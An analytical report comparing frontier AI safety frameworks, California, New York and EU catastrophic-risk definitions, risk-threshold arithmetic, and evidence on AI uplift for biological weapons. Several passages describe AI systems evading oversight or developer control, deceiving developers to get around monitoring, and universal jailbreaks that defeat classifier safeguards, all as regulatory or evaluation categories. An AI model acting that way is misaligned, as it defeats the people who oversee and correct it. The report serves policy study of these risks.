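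Two other rules are also stricter for AI research than for misuse. Google requires safeguards against misuse only before releasing a model externally, but it requires safeguards for the AI research levels before high-risk internal use as well. When judging misuse, it can also consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards (an argument from marginal risk). Its corresponding list for AI research omits this consideration.

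The security levels are recommendations for the whole industry, and Google can accept less. It may judge its security adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or because the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google says the whole field must adopt level 4 for automated research, but if no competitor did, it could continue with weaker protection and still follow its own framework. In 2024 it said that if safeguards weren't ready in time, it would pause development or release, or take additional precautions. Version 3.1 makes adequate security a condition of further development, but the loose test of adequacy makes a halt unlikely.

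### AI research as a cross-cutting risk factor

Google treats AI research so strictly because, if badly managed, it could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". Google DeepMind calls AI research abilities a possible "cross-cutting risk factor", meaning they could make several kinds of severe harm more likely at once. The harm might come through misuse, misalignment or "structural risks", which usually means dangers from the way AI changes competition between companies and states.

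This is close to Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, but applied to severe harm rather than existential catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faster research brings dangerous abilities forward by two years, before anyone has prepared for them. The annual chance of an engineered pandemic rises from 1% to 1.3%, of a disastrous cyberattack from 2% to 2.5%, and of loss of control from 0.5% to 0.9%. If at most one of these happens in a year, the total risk rises by 1.2 percentage points, more than the increase in any one of them. Yet the model that sped up the research might show no ability to help with weapons or hacking in any test.

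Google applies the term only to AI research. AI could also raise several risks at once by worsening relations between great powers, but Google has no level for that. Its CBRN category covers help with developing, preparing or carrying out a threat, which doesn't obviously include bad advice to a government during a nuclear crisis.

Google has also changed how it defines acceleration. In 2024 the lower level covered a model that *could* significantly accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Under version 3.1 the model must already have been used to accelerate research, and Google no longer gives a figure. Like OpenAI's measure of how fast it produces new models, this is a lagging indicator, so thieves could take the model before Google confirms that it has reached the level. The alert threshold should give some earlier warning, but Google doesn't publish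 where it is set.

Google plans to judge these levels partly by the pace of its own research, because it thinks no outsider is likely to try harder to get its models to do AI research. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported that the research process as a whole had not sped up significantly, though some parts were becoming automated with people still involved.

### A lower level for losing control

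Google's framework treats misalignment less strictly than AI research. Misalignment's own entry is the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which by definition concerns significant rather than severe harm. Google recommends no particular security for this level and requires no safety case.

Google DeepMind's current framework is still stricter on misalignment in some ways than the previous edition. *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) treated misalignment as an exploratory subject. It called its misalignment levels critical, but they were "for illustration only", and it had no rules for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The current edition calls the level tracked instead, and once a model reaches it, Google has to assess the risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk internal use. If Google finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring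 the model's written reasoning. It can also accept a model without them if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.

The label makes more sense alongside the AI research levels. Google thinks misalignment starts to matter when a model can evade basic oversight, and could become severe once the model can speed up or automate research. A deceptive model that is poor at research would have less chance to corrupt its successors, but it might still be an excellent hacker or help run a power grid, where the damage it could do has little to do with research skill. It seems strange to classify a model that might significantly undermine human control as less than severe by default.

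A GovAI staff member's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the definition "notably vague" and finds no indication of which tests would show that a model had reached the level. The reviewer considers this arguably the most important tracked level to get right. The reviewer welcomes tracked levels in general, because Google used to tie most of its safeguards to severe harm, but criticises the new governance section for not explaining who can block a release.

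### "Severe" without a figure

Google's glossary gives no number of deaths or sum of money for "severe" or "significant". If a model helped a small group carry out a nerve agent attack that killed 500 people, the attack would count as a catastrophe under California law. Counsel Stack's copy of the law sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack would fall below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of people. Google could class it as either severe or significant. As the GovAI reviewer points out, that choice is the only real difference between the two CBRN levels, so two careful assessors with the same test results could disagree about whether Google must write a safety case.

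The phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the expected harm must itself be severe, or that the model must make a severe event more likely. If "severe" means 10,000 deaths, a model that adds a 0.1% chance of a pandemic that kills a million people (1,000 expected deaths) would reach the critical level only on the second reading. That reading fits the framework's purpose better, but Google would then need to specify how large an increase in probability counts.

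Comparing categories is harder still. People would probably measure a weapons attack in deaths, a cyberattack mainly in money, and manipulation in something like altered elections. Without a common unit, nobody can tell whether Google is equally cautious about all three. Automated research ranks high even without one, because Google says it could lead to abilities well beyond the other critical levels.

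### Meta's method of starting from outcomes

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Google had described no formal method for choosing its categories and had attributed the choice to "early research". Version 3.1 of Google's framework uses the same phrase. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated on 7 April 2026, explains its choices in much more detail.

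Meta begins with a catastrophe it wants to prevent and works backwards. One such catastrophe is people with little or moderate skill getting hold of known chemical or biological weapons. Meta then describes events that could bring this about, such as a small group learning enough science to complete difficult laboratory procedures. Next it lists what a model would have to contribute, including specialist knowledge of the weapon agent and the ability to explain technical material to a non-expert. Finally, it designs tests for those abilities.

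Meta prefers this order because the catastrophes it wants to prevent change less than the abilities of AI models do. However, the method requires describing the catastrophe in advance, and Meta decided not to try this for loss of control. It starts instead from two failures of control, losing the ability to evaluate a model before release and losing the ability to monitor it in use, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. This is a reasonable adjustment, since many possible disasters would involve the same failures, but it means that Meta's method works best for familiar kinds of disaster.

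Automated research comes under the first failure, because new abilities might appear faster than Meta could test for them. Meta defines acceleration more exactly than Google does. Within eighteen months, models would have to master at least two of the latest benchmarks in each of several important fields, such as mathematics and scientific knowledge, and master each benchmark within six months of its publication.

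OpenAI adapted its five tests from Meta's criteria for including an outcome, which have no separate test for whether the risk can be measured. Meta classes nuclear and radiological weapons as an "emerging" risk with no threshold, because it sees access to materials as the main obstacle to a bomb and considers the tests for this risk immature. It leaves gradual harms to other safety processes, yet its main list includes large-scale online fraud as a form of cyberattack. Losses from fraud usually build up victim by victim, so Meta seems to have applied its rule about gradual harm loosely.

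Meta called the new version "more rigorous", and its thresholds are stricter. A model used to count as High or Critical only if it "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, and now it only has to contribute substantially to one. But Meta also softened its response to these models, replacing "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for Critical models and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for High models.

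Some of Meta's sample standards for those mitigations are low. On one test of questions relevant to biological weapons, Meta would want a model to respond safely to at least 80% of the questions, and to 40% under a typical set of attempts to get past the safeguards. It may demand more of riskier models.

### Four more lists, side by side

In December 2025, xAI, the maker of Grok, divided AI risk into malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). At the end of June 2026, it replaced these with four categories (xAI, 2026). Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) tracks five categories, and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has three. The table compares these lists with Meta's and includes Google's for reference.

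| Risk | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Emerging, no threshold | Within CBRN | Within CBRN | Within CBRN | Within CBRN |
| Biological weapons | Yes, with chemical | Within CBRN | Within CBRN | Within CBRN | Within CBRN |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No, apart from fraud | Named, with no section of its own | Yes | No | Yes, exploratory |
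| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Tracked level, and part of AI research |
| Automated research | Under loss of control | No | Under "advanced autonomy" | Yes | Yes |

Biological weapons and cyberattack are the only two risks that all five companies cover in full. This agrees with earlier surveys. METR found shared thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattack, models that copy themselves, and automated research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described an emerging consensus on CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattack and autonomous behaviour in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

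This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the companies did not compile their lists independently. xAI's definition of harmful manipulation matches Google's word for word, and xAI credits the European Union's code of practice for its four categories. Companies that list the same risk may have copied one another or followed the same regulator, without each studying the danger.

The nuclear row needs the most caution. Four of the five companies appear to cover nuclear weapons, but only as part of the CBRN category. A company can therefore report on the whole category after testing a model thoroughly on viruses and hardly at all on nuclear weapons. xAI's example of a request that should trigger its safeguards concerns chemical weapons. In Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, the section on how well weapons safeguards withstand attack is titled "Chemical & Biological Harm". Meta's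 entry looks weaker, but readers can see that the company has no nuclear threshold and why.

Developers treat automated research differently. Google considers it a danger to society's control over AI in general. Amazon is mainly concerned that it could lead to other severe risks, such as weapons and hacking, and has no separate category for loss of control. Microsoft lists it as one example of expert work that a model might do without people. xAI omits it but tracks deception and other behaviour that could make a model hard to control. xAI calls detailed scenarios of losing control "speculative".

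A longer list doesn't necessarily mean stricter rules, either. In December xAI promised quantitative thresholds in its framework, but the June version refers to risk tiers without giving figures for them. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on much more than their frameworks, moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade. Meta, which has no general category for manipulation, rose from sixth to fourth.

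Of these five companies, Microsoft has the plainest rule for stopping. If it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and release until its safeguards improve. This rule applies equally to all five of its risk categories. Its security policy also treats the categories alike, with requirements that depend on whether a model's risk is high or critical. A model rated high in any category needs protection against insiders and most cybercrime groups, whether the danger is a nuclear weapon or mass manipulation.

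## The size of harm that counts under California and EU rules

In the United States, developers wrote safety frameworks voluntarily until California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law's main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that this covers about five to eight companies. Each must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

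The framework has to cover "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines both by the size of the harm and by how the model causes it. In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the risk must be "foreseeable and material". The model must contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. It must also do one of three things:

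- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The list omits automated AI research, which Anthropic and Google treat more strictly than anything else. It also omits manipulation, and it covers cyberattacks more narrowly than most companies' frameworks do. An attack on a power grid seems to fall outside the definition if a gang directs the model through each stage, because people are supervising the model, but it counts if the gang gives the model a target and leaves it unsupervised.

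California's law names nuclear weapons, but it only requires a company to describe how it sets thresholds, so a company can comply without setting one for nuclear weapons. Bad advice to officers during a nuclear standoff would not count, because it is not help in making or releasing a weapon and because the law excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

Another exclusion covers information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't use the exclusion for dangerous advice just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice. This rules out one version of the marginal-risk argument that most company frameworks do not rule out.

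The figure of 50 people in SB 53 determines which risks a company has to assess and write about. It doesn't trigger any particular safeguard, and the law doesn't order anyone to stop. The threshold for reporting an incident to the state is lower. A developer must report a loss of control that injures one person. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody has to be hurt in that case, which makes the rule similar to Anthropic's threshold for sabotage.

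### New York adopts California's figure

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as first signed, set a higher threshold of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An earlier draft of California's bill had also used more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

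Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the three routes and the exclusions. The main difference is that developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident in New York and 15 days in California. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

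Large developers must register with New York by the day the RAISE Act takes effect. In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The EU's four specified risks

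The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, but the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers must always assess under the Code: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

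OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains what each of these means in practice:

- CBRN covers accidents as well as attacks, and includes both making weapons easier to get and making them more harmful.
- Cyber offence covers help that a model gives to human attackers, which California's definition mostly omits.
- Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting people's behaviour, for example to interfere in an election.
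- Loss of control also covers acts that a model commits by itself and that would be crimes, such as assault or theft, if a person did them.

The Code sets no minimum number of deaths. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the model. Speed and irreversibility make a risk more likely to qualify, but neither is essential. OpenAI's framework tracks a harm only if it is instantaneous or irremediable, so a slow and reversible harm could qualify under the Code but not under OpenAI's framework. The Code also gives weight to risks that can trigger other systemic risks, which include some of what Ord calls risk factors.

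Besides the four specified risks, developers must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to democratic processes and risks from concentration of power. A company has to consider these, but it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of these kinds.

Under the Code, the developer estimates the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk it identifies. It then defines tiers of model capability and explains why staying within them keeps both that risk and the overall risk acceptable. It can go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors. The Code comes closer than the American laws to requiring a probability, but developers can give the estimate in words, such as "moderate", and decide for themselves what is acceptable.

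### OpenAI's second list

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI said in the announcement that its Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The two documents define catastrophic risk differently, as the company warns they may.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
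|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, in a single incident |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Nuclear weapons | Research category | Named under CBRN, but absent from the higher tiers |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Named, but "exploratory", with no published tiers |
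| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Evading human control | Research categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |

The legal document's death threshold is perhaps a hundred times lower than the Preparedness Framework's, but its capability threshold for biological weapons is the same. Its Tier 2 for these weapons has nearly the same wording as the Framework's High level. A model that only "lowers barriers to experts" stays in Tier 1, the lowest tier. It would stay there even if it helped an expert make a nerve agent that killed 60 people, an attack large enough to count under the legal document. OpenAI does not seem to have derived its tiers from the number of deaths.

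OpenAI's figure also leaves out serious injuries, which California counts. The omission may have no legal effect, because OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it covers every catastrophic risk under the California law.

Because of the EU Code, OpenAI's published rules cover manipulation again, a year after the company dropped persuasion. OpenAI still argues that monitoring after release will usually work better than testing beforehand. The Code requires capability tiers for all four specified risks, but OpenAI has published none for manipulation. The public document is only a summary of the framework that OpenAI gives to EU officials, and the full version may include those tiers.

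Anthropic's policy, too, leaves the legal figures to separate documents.

### From 50 people to extinction

The table puts the definitions on one scale by assuming 5,000 for "thousands", 15 million deaths for COVID-19, and 8 billion for the world population.

| Where the definition appears | Size of harm | People | Times the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York law | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | 50 | |
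| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | 5,000 | 100 |
| Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse | 15 million | 3,000 |
| The 2022 forecasting tournament | More than a tenth of humanity killed | 800 million | About 50 |
| The 2023 statement | Extinction | 8 billion | 10 |

The largest of the five harms is 160 million times the smallest, yet people in the same debate can call all of them catastrophic, or treat them as the kind of harm that frameworks exist to prevent. The widest gap is between OpenAI's threshold and Anthropic's, and the death toll from a nuclear attack on one city would fall between the two. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed roughly 100,000 people, which is twenty times the figure used here for OpenAI but less than a hundredth of the death toll from COVID-19.

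The rows are not perfectly comparable. California counts injuries and requires a single incident, the tournament allowed the harm to occur over five years, and Anthropic compares overall consequences, which could include economic damage. The laws and OpenAI's framework also have separate thresholds for financial losses, and a cyberattack might cause $1 billion in losses without hurting anyone.

A lower threshold does not necessarily mean stricter treatment. Many risks meet California's threshold and so enter a company's reports, whereas Anthropic uses its own to select a few risks for its most demanding recommendations. Every larger disaster also meets California's threshold of 50, so any ranking of a pandemic against a chemical attack on a train still has to come from the companies' own thresholds.

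### A size without a probability

None of these bars includes a probability. In SB 53, "foreseeable and material" might exclude a very remote risk, but the law doesn't say how remote. Without a probability, nobody can work out the expected harm:

expected deaths per year = chance of the event per year × deaths if it happens

The following invented cases show why this matters. Each gives the chance that a model adds.

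| Event | Added chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year | Bars it clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chemical attack | 1 in 100 | 60 | 0.6 | California |
| Large chemical attack | 1 in 20 | 4,000 | 200 | California, OpenAI |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | 15 million | 150 | California, OpenAI, COVID-19 |
| The same pandemic, far less likely | 1 in a billion | 15 million | 0.015 | California, OpenAI, COVID-19 |

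A company that only used a threshold the size of COVID-19 would act on the one-in-a-billion pandemic and ignore the large chemical attack, even though the attack's expected death toll is more than 10,000 times higher. Under California's threshold, all four count equally. Measures other than expected deaths can also be reasonable. For example, someone might care more about a disaster from which society could not recover, but they would still need to know how likely it was.

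*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. In many industries with two such limits, operators whose risk falls in between must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

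The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%. Spread evenly over 78 years, that gives an average person at least a 1 in 37,000 chance of dying that way each year, which is between the two British limits. The AI experts' forecast of 12% gives about 1 in 6,500, which is above the upper limit and would be unacceptable in Britain if the risk came from a power station. This test is somewhat stricter on AI than on a power station, because the British limits apply to one plant and the forecasts cover AI from every developer.

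### Numerical limits for AI

Koessler and her colleagues at GovAI want companies to set risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. For now, a company would use these limits to help choose its capability thresholds, and would rely mainly on the capability thresholds to decide whether to release a model.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company will accept no more than 50 expected deaths a year from biological attacks that its model makes possible. It thinks a successful attack would kill 5,000 people and that one group a year will try. The most uplift it can allow is then:

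50 ÷ (1 attempt × 5,000 deaths) = 0.01

The model may therefore raise a group's chance of success by up to one percentage point. If tests suggest a larger increase, the company needs stronger safeguards. It could apply the same limit of 50 expected deaths to cyberattacks, so that it doesn't accidentally tolerate far more danger in one category than in another. Setting the limit before a model is finished also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable.

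The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities reliably, which Koessler and colleagues accept is the biggest weakness of their proposal. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Companies also know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might attack. In the example, the company can test uplift but can only guess at the number of attempts. The allowable uplift falls to a tenth of a percentage point if ten groups try each year, and rises to ten points if one group tries every ten years. A company that wanted to release its model could therefore choose a low estimate of the number of attempts.

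Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates, or that companies have different assessors estimate each step of an attack so that no one person can easily skew the result. Neither would supply the missing data. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to make release depend on one number, but a much weaker reason not to publish an estimate. A company that sets its threshold at "meaningful" help has already decided how much risk to accept, and the decision is harder to challenge because the company hasn't written the amount down.

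Even with better data, someone would have to decide how much risk is too much. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly chance that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Koessler and colleagues think governments have the best claim to make this decision for AI. California, New York and the EU have so far left it to the companies.

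Whoever sets a limit must also decide which risks it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three rocket launch hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast), but later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI developer with a separate limit for each category of risk could stay within every limit while its total risk grew with each category it added. The EU Code requires developers to judge the overall risk as well, but SB 53 does not.

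## Biological weapons: the threshold that triggered safeguards in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both turned on their stronger safeguards for the first time in 2025 because of the risk of biological weapons. After testing its model, each company was no longer confident that the model fell short of the threshold, so it acted as if the model had crossed it. Neither company had shown that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Since then, models have outscored most experts on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI finished the work no more often than novices without it.

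### Why developers started with biology

A contagious disease can spread far beyond its first victims, so a small group could in principle use one to cause a catastrophe. If each infected person infects two others, ten cases lead to more than 10,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection. A chemical weapon or a bomb harms the people near it, so killing a hundred times as many people takes far more of the weapon.

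Lack of knowledge is also a large part of what stops people from making biological weapons, and chatbots can provide that knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out the company's hypothesis that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning to work in a laboratory. The hardest parts are troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and rarely write down. A nuclear bomb requires fissile material, which governments guard. No ingredient of a biological weapon is as scarce, so good advice could remove more of the difficulty.

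Finally, developers can test the relevant skills fairly safely. Scientists and attackers need much the same skills to work out why an experiment failed, so a company can ask a model about harmless laboratory work and compare its answers with those of experts. The safety of testing is unrelated to how dangerous biological weapons are, and critics can fairly ask how much it influenced the choice.

### The decisions of May and July 2025

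Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, did not need its level 3 safeguards, but thought that a model in the near future might. It began preparing them then, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In May it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 with level 2. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the higher level, according to the same report, but its policy required that level for any model it couldn't show to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

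One reason for the doubt was an uplift trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Expert graders gave the plans an average of 25% in the internet-only group, 42% in the Sonnet 4 group and 63% in the Opus 4 group, which was about two and a half times the internet-only average. The trial graded only written plans, and nobody tried to carry one out.

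The new level 3 safeguards used separate AI systems, called classifiers, to read users' questions and the model's answers as they appeared and block only a small class of dangerous material. Anthropic mainly wanted to stop "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably get past a model's defences and let an attacker extract long chains of instructions. It did not try to block every isolated fact, since many are in ordinary textbooks. It also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks.

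To protect the model's weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access. It also began limiting how fast data could leave its secure systems. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit gives security staff time to notice a theft in progress. For a hypothetical model that takes up a terabyte, a limit of ten megabytes a second would stretch the copying to almost 28 hours.

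OpenAI followed on 17 July with its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). ChatGPT Agent could browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step research. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

ChatGPT Agent was not clearly more dangerous than OpenAI's earlier model o3. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* notes that Agent correctly answered four of ten difficult biology questions, while o3 averaged 1.5. But *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a forum post, found that the two performed similarly across OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI had not treated o3 as High, and it seems to have treated Agent differently partly because it had become less willing to assume that a borderline model was safe.

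According to the post, OpenAI had previously been able to argue that its models were safe because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous, but from then on its argument depended on the safeguards working. Google DeepMind reached a similar point that August, when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold that the company sets below its critical level for CBRN weapons.

### Failing to rule out an ability

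A company can show that a model has crossed a threshold, show that it hasn't, or fail to show either. Suppose that a company's threshold is a doubling of a novice's chance of success, and that its tests put the true effect somewhere between two limits, L and H:

- if L is above 2, the tests show that the model has crossed the threshold
- if H is below 2, the tests rule it out
- if L is below 2 and H is above it, they do neither

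In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could neither confirm nor rule out that their models could help people make biological weapons. Under a precautionary rule, a company applies the safeguards unless it can rule that ability out, so poor tests lead to more protection. *Risky Business*, a paper from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers.

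Written tests push companies towards this third position. A model that can't answer basic questions about laboratory work probably can't teach anyone to do it, so a low score is good evidence of safety, but a high score shows only that the model has knowledge that might be useful. As scores rose, developers lost this evidence of safety without gaining evidence that their models were dangerous.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if the model was below the threshold. In August 2026 it was still undecided about whether its models had crossed the lower weapons threshold, but was acting as though they had, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution.

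Using safeguards as a precaution has drawbacks. Anthropic admits that the filters sometimes block legitimate biologists. A company that has already adopted safeguards also has less reason to fund the difficult studies that would show whether it needs them.

### Troubleshooting tests

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four tests to help decide whether it belonged at the High level. PhD-level scientists wrote or answered the questions, most of which concern experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI's benchmark for three of the tests is roughly the score needed to place in the top fifth of the experts who took them. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, the benchmark is the score from choosing the experts' most common answer to each question.

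| Test | Questions | Expert benchmark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because it trains its models to decline some of these questions, which they may still be able to answer. Astra beat the benchmark on three of the four tests with this adjustment and on two without it. The adjustment applies to 16 of the 60 questions on the tacit knowledge test, more than enough to change the result.

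The benchmarks come from small groups: 36 virologists for the first test, 19 scientists for the second and 12 for the last. OpenAI thinks the third and fourth tests may be saturated, meaning they can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one, and is considering retiring them. It concluded that Astra should have High safeguards, but said laboratory studies might eventually change that.

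OpenAI tests for the Critical level differently because that level concerns experts designing new threats. It now uses four prediction tasks, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, and checks the model's answers against unpublished laboratory results. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. These thresholds are less solid than the expert scores in the table. OpenAI calls them preliminary and based them largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

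### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2025 trial that tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. All participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

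The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure liquids accurately, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus and measure genetic material. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included some they did not need. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

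| Outcome | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) as their main measure. AI made no detectable difference on that measure. The result for growing cells fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

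So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence in either direction. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishing, the study would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from AI. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

After seeing the results, the researchers therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

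The trial would be good evidence that these models fell short of a threshold set at a tripling of success, but this range could neither show nor rule out that they had crossed one set at a doubling. Developers define their thresholds as "meaningful" or "significant" help without giving a number, so even this trial can't settle whether mid-2025 models had reached them. Hong and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed definition of meaningful uplift for novices.

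The trial was also easier than a real attack because it left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't need to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But they had eight weeks and limited training in using AI, while a determined attacker could take much longer and become better at getting useful answers.

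### Why exam scores and laboratory results differ

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked only at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. On one coding task, the average score was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without. The exception was a test that required long answers about virology. AI users scored slightly lower on it (0.53 against 0.58), but the difference was too small to mean much.

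Part of the gap arises because experts write exam questions precisely and include the relevant details, while a novice in a laboratory may not know which details matter or notice that an answer is wrong. When participants in the laboratory trial had to choose materials and work out how to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

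Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. The AI group's confidence in the models fell between weeks two and eight, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The participants may have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

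Some of these obstacles could disappear quickly. Newer models may make fewer errors with DNA, and a camera or headset could let a model watch someone work. The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers had released newer ones by the time it was published in February 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

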